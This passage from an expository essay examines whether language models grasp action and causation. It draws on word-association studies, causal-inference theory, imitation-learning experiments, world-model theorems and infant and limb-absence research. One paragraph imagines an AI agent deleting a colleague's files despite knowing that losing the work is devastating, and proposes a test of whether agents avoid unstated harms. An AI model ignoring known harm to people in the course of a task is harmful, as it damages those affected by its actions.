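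The researchers then sorted the answers into four categories. The instructions give example answers for the noun "sympathy". "Hug" is sensorimotor because people can perceive it, "friends" is social, and "joy" is an internal state or emotion. "Sun" is a verbal association, a category that also includes other abstract words. For each noun, the researchers calculated the share of answers in each category. They then correlated people's shares with the model's across nouns, separately for each category, and averaged the four correlations.

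The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a correlation of 0.37, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.97, the correlation expected between two groups of people. GPT-5.4 reached 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26. Larger models did not consistently score higher. The small Qwen3 8B came second, and Gemma 3 27B came last, well behind the smaller Gemma models. The three leading commercial models that the study examined most closely gave far more verbal associations than people did and far fewer internal states and emotions, and the rest showed the same pattern. They gave about as many sensorimotor and social answers as people, but often for different words.

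Part of the gap could come from how the answers were sorted and how the words were translated. Another language model sorted the answers, and it agreed with a human expert on 67% of them, whereas two human coders had agreed on 77%. This mattered little, because sorting the answers of three models by hand changed the average correlation by only about 0.01. Translation is a more serious problem. The people in the 2018 study responded to German nouns, while the models received English translations, and "Schuld", for example, can mean guilt, fault or debt. Chlapanis and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, using 236 abstract words from a study whose instructions were in English. The task was to give five clues that would help a partner guess the word. The best correlation was still only about 0.36 in the full results (the main text gives 0.33), against a ceiling of 0.91.

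That ceiling compares one panel of about 30 people with another, and an average over 30 people is much steadier than any one person's answers. The paper's own figures allow a rough estimate of how one person would do. By the standard formula for the reliability of averages, two individuals would have a correlation of about

0.909 / (30 − 29 × 0.909) ≈ 0.25,

and one individual would have a correlation with the panel of about √(0.25 × 0.909) ≈ 0.48. Against 0.48, a score of 0.36 looks much less alien than it does against 0.91. The comparison is still generous to the models, because averaging each model's ten attempts removes some of the randomness that a single human list contains. It also cannot explain why the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Odd individuals would normally be odd in different ways.

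Chlapanis and colleagues regard the gap as specific to abstract concepts, but their results for concrete words do not fully support this. Models did better on concrete words, but their best score was 0.53, while the ceiling for people's answers was also above 0.9.

The models did much better when asked directly. Each model rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, based on how strongly it associated them with things such as emotion, morality, colour and time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings. The human ceiling is 0.89 in the main text but 0.78 in the appendix. If the appendix is correct, the best model practically matches people. Larger models generally did better, mainly because they were better at rating sensory content.

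Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.87 on the sensory scales but 0.39 on the one scale for self-motion, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.88 and 0.12. Larger models were not reliably better on self-motion, and the best score, 0.69, came from the relatively small Gemma 3 12B. The strongest models therefore largely lack the sensory weakness that Xu and colleagues found in models from 2023, at least on these scales, but they are still weak on movement. A single scale applied to nouns is a limited test of what a model knows about movement, and verbs such as "push" would make a better one.

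The models also represent some of this content internally. Chlapanis and colleagues studied two Gemma models using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features. For most kinds of content, the best features had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 with human ratings. The researchers then steered the smaller model by holding one feature at a high value while it listed properties. This increased social answers by 14.7%, internal-state answers by 9.4%, and sensorimotor answers by about 5% with either the sensory or the motor feature. The features therefore influence what the model lists, but the researchers treat steering as a check on their method, not a way to close the gap. The features' labels are also imprecise. When the researchers had a language model interpret some examples, a "self-motion" feature seemed to respond to forceful or momentous events,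 and a "social" one to family relationships.

Words about agency draw on all of this content. An apology is something a person does, usually to somebody, and often with a feeling of regret. If the general pattern holds for "apology", a model should identify it as social and emotional, but without specific prompting it may produce "forgiveness" or "etiquette" before a hot face and a dry mouth. This is a prediction, because none of these studies reports separate results for such words. The studies also don't establish why the models produce too few emotional associations. Chlapanis and colleagues attribute the surplus of verbal associations to training on next-word prediction, but the models they tested had also had post-training, which may train a model to answer like a reference book. Running the same task on the pretrained versions would help separate the two effects.

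### Whether different associations show different understanding

According to some theories of grounded cognition, a word's meaning includes its sensory, emotional and social associations. A model without those associations would then mean something different by the word, or something less. But people's associations also vary a good deal. For "negligence", a lawyer might list "duty" and "damages", and an injured cyclist might list "pain" and "lorry", yet they can still mean the same thing by the word.

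*Symbols and grounding in large language models* draws the more careful conclusion that if grounded and ungrounded representations of the same concept differ measurably, they can't both be equally good models of the human mind. This is a good reason not to use a language model as a stand-in for people in a psychology experiment, but a weaker reason to deny that the model understands negligence, unless understanding negligence requires thinking about it as people typically do.

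The blind participants who sorted fruit could name the colours but did not group by them, much as models can rate a word's emotional content but seldom list it. In both cases, the lack of experience shows less in answers to direct questions than in which knowledge gets used without prompting. This is harmless with fruit, since there are many sensible ways to sort it.

Whether a model uses what it knows without being prompted matters more for responsibility. Someone about to delete a colleague's files is supposed to think of the colleague without being asked. If a model can say that losing a year's work is devastating, but this has no effect on its decision to delete the files, it fails to use its knowledge of harm where responsibility requires it. Lists of associations cannot show whether this happens, because listing has no consequences and a model may take account of a harm that it would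 never have listed. A better test would give an agent a task that would harm someone, leave the harm out of the instructions, and check whether the agent's plan avoids it.

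## Learning what causes what without acting

An agent can avoid causing harm only if it knows what its actions would cause. Text is full of statements about causes, but there are two old reasons to doubt that reading them is enough. First, the idea of a cause may come from acting. Second, people usually can't find out what causes what just by watching, and watching seems to be all a model does in pretraining.

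### Whether the idea of a cause comes from acting

David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that people learn what their will can do the same way they learn about all other causes, by finding that one kind of event regularly follows another. He rejected the natural assumption that they learn what causing is from the inside, by deciding to raise an arm and feeling it rise. Someone who wills a movement, he argued, notices the willing and then the movement, but nothing that connects them. A man whose arm has just become paralysed feels the same when he tries to move it as anyone else does, so the feeling can't show that he has the power to move it. Hume added that nobody can tell by introspection why the will moves the fingers but not the liver.

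On that view, a system that has never acted lacks some examples of causation but has not missed a special source of the idea. Peter Menzies and Huw Price gave acting a larger role in *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993). According to their agency theory, one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. The theory looks circular, because "bringing about" sounds like another term for causing. Menzies and Price reply that people don't have to learn the phrase from a definition. From an early age, people achieve one thing by doing another, and they can learn what "bringing about" means from this experience, much as they learn "looks red" from seeing red things. This is compatible with Hume's argument, because it requires only ordinary experience of succeeding at something.

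Menzies and Price's reply shows that acting is one way to acquire the concept of causation, but not that it is the only way, so it doesn't rule out a model trained on text alone having the concept. Their comparison with colour also suggests that a learner can understand a lot without the relevant experience, as people born blind do with colour. A system that had never acted might likewise know a great deal about causes and lack only familiarity with acting.

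The agency theory has trouble with causes that nobody could bring about, such as the friction between continental plates that produces an earthquake. Menzies and Price answer that such events resemble others that people can bring about. James Woodward avoids the problem in *Making Things Happen* (2003) by leaving out the agent. On his account, called interventionism, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention on X must override X's usual causes, must not affect Y except through X, and must be unrelated to anything else that affects Y. If a book falls off a shelf and knocks down a barometer's needle, that is an intervention on the needle, although nobody did anything. If the gust that arrives ahead of a storm knocks the needle down, that is not an intervention, because the gust and the storm come together. A meteorologist who sees the storm on a satellite picture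 and pushes the needle down to match has not intervened in this sense either, although she is an agent acting freely.

Woodward's conditions mention causes, so someone who lacked the concept of causation could not learn it from them. Menzies and Price can still claim to explain how people first acquire it. But interventionism gives no reason why the interventions a person learns from must be their own.

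### Seeing a needle fall and pushing it down

Suppose air pressure is low on 30% of days and a barometer needle falls exactly when the pressure is low. The probability of a storm is 0.8 after low pressure and 0.1 otherwise. The needle has no effect on the weather.

Someone who sees that the needle is down can be certain that the pressure is low, so the probability of a storm is

P(storm | needle down) = 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.8.

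Now suppose that someone pushes the needle down by hand. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, describe an intervention of this kind as forcing a variable to take a particular value, which they write as "do". Without the intervention, the probability of any combination of pressure, needle and weather is a product of three factors:

P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(storm | pressure).

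Pushing the needle removes the second factor, because the pressure no longer determines where the needle is. The other two factors stay as they were. The position of the needle therefore reveals nothing about the pressure, which is still low with probability 0.3:

P(storm | do(needle down)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31.

This is simply the probability of a storm on any day.

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different. Suppose the needle fell yesterday and a storm came. Would the storm still have come if someone had held the needle up? The needle's fall shows that the pressure was low, and holding the needle up would not have changed the pressure or anything else the storm depended on, so the storm would certainly have come. This answer differs from the interventional probability of 0.31 because it uses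 what happened yesterday.

It is harder to say whether yesterday's storm would have come if the pressure had been normal. Low pressure would bring a storm on 80% of days, and normal pressure would bring one on 10%. If those 10% of days all fall within the 80%, one in eight of the storms that come with low pressure would have come anyway (0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125). If they all fall within the other 20%, none of those storms would have. Experiments that set the pressure cannot show which is true, because no day can have both low and normal pressure. Whether a child would have lived if the driver had had the car serviced is the same kind of question.

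### What watching leaves open

An observer who knows no meteorology might have years of records showing that a barometer's needle is down on 30% of days, and that storms come on 80% of those days and 10% of the others. A world in which the falling needle causes the storms could produce the same records. In that world, pushing the needle down would raise the probability of a storm to 80%, whereas in the real world it would stay at 31%. More years of records would make the percentages more precise but would not favour either explanation. Adding air pressure to the records would not help either, because in this example the pressure and the needle always change together.

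Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, cite a general version of this result, the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that observations of a system cannot settle what would happen under interventions without some causal assumptions. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this framework, argued in 2018 that a machine learning system that only optimises some property of observed data, without reference to the world outside the data, can learn only associations, whatever its objective.

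A language model in pretraining looks like such a system, but unlike the weather records, its text includes reports of interventions and explanations of causes. For example, a father might complain that his son jammed the barometer at "stormy" for a week of sunshine, or a textbook might explain that the needle responds to air pressure. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the results of an experiment are still interventional data for someone who only reads about them. They also give the example of debugging descriptions, in which a programmer changes one line, runs the program again, and reports what happened and why. The model is passive because it did not choose the change, but it still receives the result of an intervention.

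Such reports vary in quality. Someone who writes that she took a remedy and felt better the next day probably took it when she felt worst, and she might have improved without it. Her act fails Woodward's condition that an intervention be unrelated to the outcome's other causes. People are also more likely to write about remedies that seemed to work. A model trained on text therefore receives good and bad experiments, along with people's explanations of both, and has to learn which to rely on.

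### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues distinguish between learning the causes in one system and learning how to find causes. In their formal argument, an expert works with many different systems of variables. In each system, the expert first sets every variable in turn and watches the effects, then uses the results to reach a goal. A learner that only imitates the expert can copy the first stage in a new system, because the steps are always the same. The results then contain all the information it needs for the second stage. The learner could in principle use them well, although the argument does not guarantee that it will.

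Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a small network, using systems of five variables, A to E, each with a new set of causal links. The network learned only to predict the expert's actions. In all of its training examples, D had no influence on E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in systems where D strongly influenced E and asked it to make E as large as possible. It earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert's strategy much more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever earlier action had given the highest value of E or relying on correlations.

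This success depended on varied training. In the main experiment, the network trained on 1,277 patterns of links. With only 428, it did less well in new systems, and with 195 it did poorly.

The network's success also depended on what it could find out during the test. In two further versions, the researchers either removed the experimental stage or had the network watch the variables change by themselves instead. The network performed much worse in both. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that a passive learner can acquire causal strategies as long as it can intervene when it meets a new system. The comparison shows that the learner needs the results of interventions on that system, but not that it has to intervene itself, because no version let the network watch someone else experiment on the new system.

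The test with a language model used Chinchilla, a pretrained model with 70 billion weights. In each game, the model saw three identical objects and changed the colour, shape or texture of one. It then learned whether choosing that object earned a reward. After three such experiments, it had to choose among three objects that each stood out in a different way. The prompt contained four complete example games, in which only two of the properties, such as colour and shape, ever determined the reward. In the test game, the third property did. The model generally succeeded if the examples included explanations and reasoning, but not if they omitted both.

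The result is impressive for a model trained only to predict text, but the model needed a lot of help. The researchers tried ten sets of examples for each condition and kept the one that worked best on games like those in the examples. The examples also showed experiments in a fixed order. Performance dropped drastically when the example player instead stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer and texture was the property held back. None of those examples included a test of texture. Chinchilla could apply an experimental routine to a new case, but it seems to have relied heavily on seeing the whole routine.

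Imitation can also fail when an expert acts on information that the learner never sees, a risk that Lampinen and colleagues discuss with reference to work by Pedro Ortega and others. Suppose a forecaster writes "storm" only after checking the air pressure. A model trained on her logbook will learn that storms tend to follow the word. If the model then writes "storm" itself without any information about the pressure, it will be wrong if it treats its own word as evidence about the weather. According to Ortega and colleagues, training on an expert's demonstrations alone cannot in general prevent this error, and their remedy requires access to the expert during training. Lampinen and colleagues found cases in which imitation works despite such hidden influences, but they expect that active training will usually work better.

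### The causal parrots argument

Zečević and colleagues agree that text contains causal facts but draw the opposite conclusion. For example, a researcher can infer that air gets colder at higher altitudes from measurements of altitude and temperature, or can read it in an encyclopedia. They suggest that people use "understanding" to mean learning from the measurements, which someone who only reads the article hasn't done. They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact appeared in its training text and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training error. On this view, the model is a "causal parrot" that has learned correlations between causal statements.

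They admit that they cannot prove the conjecture, because they would have to trace the facts behind each answer in the training data. Their own tests give it mixed support. They asked 20 questions of the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", with chains of different lengths. GPT-3 answered 45% correctly, and GPT-4 answered all of them correctly. GPT-4 may have seen the questions in training, because an earlier version of the paper was already public. But it also correctly answered all six questions about invented things such as "quabs" and "blaongs", which no encyclopedia describes.

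A defender of the conjecture could point out that the pattern of inference was probably in the training text, even if the quabs were not. But applying a familiar pattern to unfamiliar things is a large part of what people call reasoning. If it counts as parroting, the charge is much less serious. The contrast between measuring and reading would also count against most people who know that smoking causes cancer, because they learned it from others. Zečević and colleagues themselves remark that people recall the fact about altitude without consulting any data.

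The parrot argument is more persuasive as an explanation of mistakes. A system that relies on what people usually write should go wrong when the evidence it is given contradicts that. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models data on a drink and people's health. The drink was beneficial in one version of the data and harmful in the other, and each version was used twice, with the drink named "HealthPlus" and then "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash always called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four cases, so it was right equally often, but its mistakes didn't follow the name.

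The same researchers built a larger test with 75 questions about common statistical traps. In one trap, a drug seems to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old, because age affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. The best of ten models, o4-mini, earned 41% of the marks when answering directly and 43% when it could write code to analyse the data. Its score for direct answers fell from 61% on the questions with the most hints to 18% on those with none. The hints gave the common cause and an instruction to adjust for it. The model could therefore often make the correction when prompted, but seldom did so otherwise. Similarly, models in the word-association studies rated emotional content well but rarely mentioned it.

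These percentages include marks for explaining the trap, so they are not rates of correct verdicts. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to newer ones. The failures are also little evidence about the role of acting, because people without statistical training have acted all their lives and, as Du and colleagues note, frequently fall into the same traps.

Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to rule out memorized answers by writing questions from news published after the models' training data ended. All four models did worse than on older tests, and Claude 3 Opus scored below 70% on the harder set. Chi and colleagues attribute the drop to the material being new, but the harder set was also designed to include misleading causal relationships, which could lower scores even for familiar events. The models'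 training data ended between 2021 and 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

### What competent behaviour implies

Richens and Everitt proved that an agent, however it was trained, must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it keeps making good decisions under a large enough range of changes to that environment.

The barometer illustrates how the proof works. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly predicting, without seeing the needle, whether there will be a storm. An experimenter announces that with probability *q* she will make the pressure low, and that otherwise she will prevent any storm. The probability of a storm is then 0.8*q*, which passes 0.5 when *q* passes 0.625, so an agent that always makes the better prediction switches from "no storm" to "storm" at *q* = 0.625. Someone who knows only where the agent switches can calculate 0.5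 / 0.625 = 0.8, the probability of a storm when the pressure is low. If the experimenter announces that she will push the needle down instead of lowering the pressure, the probability of a storm is 0.31*q*, and the agent should never predict one. An agent that confused pushing the needle with seeing it fall would still switch at 0.625. With enough such announcements, an observer can work out the whole causal structure from the agent's choices. If those choices are slightly worse than optimal, the observer gets an approximation that may miss weak causal links.

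The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must know which change has occurred and cope with changes to every variable that affects its score. Its decision must also have no effect on the environment, as when it predicts the weather. Richens and Everitt expected the result to hold without this last condition, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a follow-up paper whose title describes such an extension.

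*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents whose actions do change their surroundings. A world model here means a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The agent has to pursue long sequences of goals, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Suppose a valve opens on 80% of a robot's attempts, and the robot must choose whether to aim for at most *k* successes in 100 attempts or more than *k*. A competent robot will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 60 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 95. The value of *k* at which it switches shows roughly what it has learned about the valve.

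In general, an observer can recover each probability *P* from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where *n* is the greatest number of goals in a sequence that the agent can handle. For *P* = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.19 if *n* is 11, and about 0.06 if *n* is 101. An agent that handles longer tasks must therefore have learned more about what its actions do. Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing of the kind follows for agents that pursue only immediate results. Their main theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely, where the probabilities never change and every state can be reached from every other. Few real workplaces are like this.

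*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes some of these conditions. Its results require the agent to perform well only on average, and they allow it to choose at random. An agent that sees only part of its environment must still have a memory that distinguishes between histories with different likely futures, but an observer can no longer read the underlying probabilities from its choices. Nayebi counts the recovered model as causal only if choosing an action is equivalent to an intervention. The meteorologist who pushes the needle only when she has seen a storm coming would not meet this condition.

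None of these theorems requires the agent to have acted during training, so a model trained only on text would also have a causal model if it made good decisions under the required range of changes. The theorems therefore don't support the claim that causal knowledge has to come from acting, but they don't show that any particular language model has such knowledge. In the drink example, GPT-4o does not meet the conditions, because changing an irrelevant name reversed its verdict. Richens and Everitt add that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined, so a text-trained model's knowledge is limited by the experiments and explanations in the text.

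An agent "has" a causal model here only in the sense that an observer could calculate the model from the agent's choices. This does not show that the agent represents causes as such or could explain them. The guarantee covers interventions but, as Nayebi proves, generally not counterfactuals. For example, an agent that could set the air pressure might decide perfectly when to do so, but its choices would not show whether it had any view on how many of the storms that came with low pressure would have come without it.

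## What acting contributes to human understanding of action

Judging responsibility requires knowing what a person was trying to do as well as what they caused. Suppose one driver swerves to miss a dog and hits a cyclist, while another steers at a cyclist on purpose. Both turn the wheel and cause an injury, but only the second intended the injury. According to a popular explanation, people recognize such differences because they understand other people's actions through their own. If so, a system that has never acted lacks something that causal knowledge would not supply.

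### The motor simulation hypothesis

Some cells in the premotor cortex of monkeys, known as mirror neurons, fire both when the monkey performs a goal-directed action and when it watches one. Brain imaging shows a similar overlap in people. Many psychologists took this as a clue to how people understand each other, and their proposal runs as follows:

1. Watching an action activates the motor program that the observer would use to perform it.
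2. That program is linked to a goal, because the observer has used it to get things.
3. The observer attributes the same goal to the other person.

Someone who has never performed the action has no program for it, so the process can't start. A strong version of the hypothesis predicts that this person will not recognise the action's goal, while a weaker version predicts only that they will be slower or make more mistakes.

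Mirror neurons alone do not support either version, because their activity could be a result of understanding the action. The brain might first identify the action by sight and general knowledge, and only then activate the motor program, perhaps to predict how the movement will continue. Researchers can test this by giving people experience of an action they couldn't perform before, or by studying people who have never been able to perform it.

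### Infants in Velcro mittens

Infants begin to reach smoothly for objects at about five or six months, and at around the same age they begin to treat other people's reaches as aimed at particular objects. The usual test, which Amanda Woodward introduced in 1998, relies on infants looking longer at what seems new to them. An actor repeatedly reaches for one of two toys, say a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right, until the infant loses interest. The toys then swap places. In some trials the actor reaches left again and takes the ball, and in others she reaches right and takes the bear. Six-month-olds look longer when she takes the ball, so the change of toy seems to matter more to them than the change of movement.

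Three-month-olds usually show no such preference. In *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions*, Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) first tested 16 of them. These infants looked at the new toy for 53.9 seconds on average and at the new path for 47.1, a difference that could easily be chance. Another 30 infants each sat at a table with a small bear and a ball, bare-handed for three minutes and then in Velcro mittens for 200 seconds. The toys stuck to the mittens, so infants could pick them up by batting at them. Half the infants had this session before Woodward's test and half had it afterwards. The actor in the test also wore a mitten.

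Of the 15 infants who had used the mittens first, 11 looked longer when the actor took the new toy, compared with 4 of the other 15. In the first group, infants who had spent more time touching a toy while looking at it responded more strongly to the new toy (a correlation of 0.57). Neither merely looking at the toys nor touching them with bare hands was reliably related to the response.

This result fits the motor simulation hypothesis, but an infant who picks up a bear also sees a hand pick it up, so seeing alone could explain the result. Gerson and Woodward (2014), in *Learning from their own actions*, separated acting from seeing. They gave 30 infants, aged about three and a half months, three minutes with the mittens. Another 30 infants, each paired with one from the first group, watched an experimenter in a mitten move the toys for at least as long as their partner had played with them.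 The observers had more exposure, averaging 65.8 seconds compared with 50.1 for the infants who acted. Even so, only the infants who had acted showed a reliable preference in the test, looking 5.5 seconds longer at the new toy than at the new path.

The two experiences still differed in other ways. The infants who acted typically made six or seven separate contacts with the toys, while the observers typically saw three. The observers also watched in one block, whereas the infants who acted played on and off. Gerson and Woodward found no sign that the number of contacts mattered, but they could not rule out an effect of timing.

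The infants' learning may also have been narrow. In a second study, another 30 infants trained with a block and a smiley face, then watched the actor reach for the usual bear and ball. They showed no preference for the new goal. However, their results did not differ reliably from those of the infants who had trained with the bear and ball, so the study is weak evidence that the learning fails to transfer.

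### What the infants learned from the mittens

Van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020), in *The sticky mittens paradigm*, reviewed 17 studies that followed the first mittens experiment. They call the effects on how infants perceive other people's actions "clear and robust" and count six independent studies that found them. The count is slightly generous because one of the six tested only untrained infants and compared them with trained infants from an earlier study.

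The review also notes that mittens training may not improve infants' reaching, which is a problem for the motor explanation. Two studies found an immediate improvement, one found an improvement only two months later, and two found none. A larger trial since then, *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study* (Van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues, 2022), assigned 96 Swedish three-month-olds to two weeks of mittens training at home, two weeks of watching a parent move the toys, or no training, and found that the mittens did not make the infants better at reaching. If infants gain no new motor skill from the training, it is hard to see how such a skill could explain what they understand.

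A defender of motor simulation can fairly reply that swiping at a toy in a mitten is itself an action, and that infants can learn it without getting better at grasping with bare hands. The actor in the original test also wore a mitten, so a motor program for mittened swiping might be enough to simulate the actor's movement. The Swedish trial measured the infants' own reaching, so its results do not show whether they came to see other people's reaches differently.

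A more serious challenge comes from infants who had no training. In five experiments, Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) showed 152 three-month-olds a person reaching for an object. In some, the person reached over a barrier to a ball, which lit up and made a sound when touched. The researchers then removed the barrier. The infants seemed to expect the hand to go straight to the ball, and looked longer when it still took the detour. They showed no such expectation if the hand had stopped short of the ball and the ball had lit up by itself.

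This suggests a different explanation of the mittens effect. An infant who has never held anything may not realise that touching a toy does anything to it. Woodward's test doesn't show this, because the actor grasps the toy and then keeps still. An infant wearing mittens learns that the toy moves once the hand reaches it, and an infant who only watches learns much the same thing from a ball that lights up on contact. In *Knowing before doing*, Liu and Almeida (2022) pooled the data from infants who could not yet reach, and concluded that clear goals and noticeable effects explain more of the results than first-person experience does. Acting would then matter because of the information it provides. Similarly, the small network that Lampinen and colleagues trained needed the results of experiments, but nothing showed it had to perform them itself.

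Something besides the information may also matter, though. Van den Berg and Gredebäck describe a combined analysis in which infants' expectations about efficient reaching were stronger after mittens training than without it. And the observers in the paired experiment saw the toys move when the mitten touched them, yet still failed the test.

### Goals without reaching

Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) suspected in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* that three-month-olds fail Woodward's test because it is ambiguous. An actor who always takes the bear on the left might want the bear or whatever is on the left. Older infants have probably learned that people usually reach for things rather than for places. A three-month-old has no reason to prefer either explanation, or to be surprised by either test event.

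The argument can be put in terms of probability. Let *p* be the infant's initial probability that a reach is for an object, and suppose the only alternative is that it is for a place. After watching some reaches, the probability should be

P(object | reaches) = *p* L_object / (*p* L_object + (1 − *p*) L_place),

where L_object and L_place are the probabilities of seeing those reaches if the actor wants the object or the place. If the bear never moves, both goals predict exactly the same reaches, so L_object equals L_place and the answer is still *p*. An older infant who starts at 0.9 will expect the actor to follow the bear, but a younger one who starts at 0.5 will expect nothing in particular. If the bear moves around and the hand follows it, L_place falls almost to zero, and both infants should conclude that the actor wants the bear.

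Woo and colleagues tested this on three-month-olds in five experiments, with 20 infants in the first and 24 in each of the others. The toys changed colour whenever the hand touched one of them. The table gives the infants' average looking times, in seconds, after the toys changed places.

| What the infants watched first | Hand goes to a different toy | Hand goes to a different place |
|---|---|---|
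| Reaches for one toy in one place | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Reaches for one toy in two places | 13.2 | 9.5 |
| Reaches for two toys in one place | 7.3 | 13.2 |
| The same, but with new hand paths in the test | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| A hand falling limply onto one toy in two places | 11.4 | 11.6 |

The infants showed no preference when the reaches were ambiguous. When the hand had followed a toy around, they looked longer if it then went to a different toy. When it had kept returning to one place, they looked longer if it then went somewhere else. The last experiment tested whether they had only noticed where the colour change began. The actor looked away and let the back of his hand drop onto the toy, and the preference disappeared. The infants therefore seem to have distinguished a reach from a mere movement, although the experiment can't show whether they relied on the actor's gaze, the control of the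 movement or the position of the hand.

These infants didn't need mittens or the ability to pick things up. This counts against the strong version of the motor simulation hypothesis, if looking times measure what researchers think they measure. Some psychologists doubt that they do. An infant may look longer at an event because it differs from the earlier ones in some simpler way, without having any idea what the actor wants.

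Three-month-olds already have some experience of acting. They have sucked, kicked and cried, and have learned that crying brings someone. Before introducing the mittens, Gerson and Woodward let the infants play with the toys bare-handed for three minutes. The infants spent an average of 13 seconds touching a toy while looking at it, and all but 3 of the 60 did so at least once. According to van den Berg and Gredebäck, even a foetus at 22 weeks moves its hand differently depending on where the hand is going.

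### Where experience helps

In their 2025 review, *Advances in understanding the perception-production link*, Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff argue that infants can make sense of an action without having performed it, citing the experiments by Woo and colleagues among other evidence. They also argue that motor experience does make a difference. In one study they describe, 18-month-olds could predict when a crawling or walking toddler would reappear from behind a screen, but 14-month-olds, who had probably done little walking, were accurate only for crawlers.

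It is hard to tell which part of the experience helps. A child who learns to walk also sees their own legs move and gets a new view of other people. In another study in the review, infants who couldn't yet walk took steps on a treadmill while watching a video of either their own legs or another infant's. Their movement-related brain activity then responded more strongly when they saw other infants walk. The size of the response did not depend on how many steps they had taken, but among those who saw their own legs, it was larger in infants who had paid more attention to the video. The useful part may have been the match between what they did and what they saw.

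Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring 12‐Month‐Old Infants’ Processing of Other People’s Manual Actions*, tried to isolate the motor contribution by temporarily restricting infants' hand movements. Forty-eight one-year-olds watched an adult reach towards a large and a small object with her hand already shaped for one of them. Each infant watched both with their hands free and with them constrained so that the thumb couldn't close against the fingers. The better an infant's fine motor skills, the more the constraint reduced the time they spent looking at the object that matched the adult's grip, especially when that grip was precise.

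The constraint did not change what the infants had seen before, so this result is better evidence for motor simulation than the mittens studies. But the effect depended on parents' ratings of their children's skill, and the constraint may simply have distracted the more dexterous infants more. Even if motor simulation explains the effect, the result shows that one-year-olds use their motor system when it is available, not that they need it.

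Motor experience may also affect some parts of understanding an action more than others. The review article *Human infants' perception and understanding of others' actions* points out that actions involve more than goals. Two people may both be trying to put a baby down, but one may do it roughly. Someone who has handled babies might notice the roughness sooner, even if everyone can see the goal.

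### People who have never had the limb or the expression

Adults born without arms provide a clearer test than infants, because they can answer questions and will never acquire the missing motor programs. *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016), by Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza, reports eight experiments with people born with absent or severely shortened arms. They perceived, anticipated, understood and remembered arm and hand actions as efficiently as other people, with some variation between individuals.

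People born without arms, like other people, tend to see a moving arm as slightly further along its path than it is, unless that position would be awkward for a real arm. Researchers had treated this bias as a sign of motor simulation, in which observers run the movement in their own motor system and get a little ahead of it. In people who have never had an arm to move, the bias must come from another source, presumably years of watching other people's arms.

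Having performed an action seems to help people recognise it when the view is poor. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested people born without arms on degraded displays such as point-light animations, in which a few moving dots stand for a person's joints. The participants recognised arm actions less accurately than leg actions in these displays, but not when the actions were shown intact. The comparison with leg actions suggests that they were not just bad at reading dots. Someone with arms might therefore have an advantage in deciding whether a blurred figure on a security recording pushed a man or tried to catch him.

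Studies of facial paralysis also suggest that people can recognise expressions without copying them. People with Moebius syndrome are born with paralysed or very weak facial muscles, and many have never been able to smile or frown. If people recognised expressions by subtly copying them, those with the syndrome should find it very difficult. In 2010, Kathleen Bogart and David Matsumoto gave an online test of facial expressions to 37 adults with the syndrome and 37 matched adults without it. The two groups were equally accurate, and accuracy was unrelated to how much participants could move their own faces. In 2020, Vannuscorps, Michael Andres and Caramazza reported that people born unable to make the relevant facial movements recognised expressions with normal efficiency. Some people with the syndrome find the task difficult, but a single person who does it normally is enough to show that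 copying isn't necessary.

### How far this applies to language models

These studies make it implausible that a language model fails to understand grasping simply because it has never grasped anything. They do not show that it could understand action without ever having acted, because the participants, like blind people judging colours, lacked only one kind of experience. Many people born without arms eat, write and pick things up with their feet, and people with facial paralysis get angry and show it in other ways.

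A defender of motor simulation could argue that people born without arms may understand hand actions through a general program for taking hold of things, which they use when they pick up a cup with a foot. Understanding an action would then require experience of pursuing a similar goal, but not of making the same movement. This version of the hypothesis is compatible with the results from people born without arms, and it would be a reason to doubt that a model trained only on text can understand action. It is much harder to test, because everyone has pursued goals of some kind. The evidence gives no reason to accept it over the simpler view that people learn what hands do by watching them.

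In the human experiments, an infant has to work out from a moving hand that someone wants the bear. A reader often doesn't have to do this, because a sentence such as "She reached for the bear" already includes the goal. A model can therefore understand many reports of actions without being able to recognise the same actions by sight, and tests that use written stories will not show whether it can.

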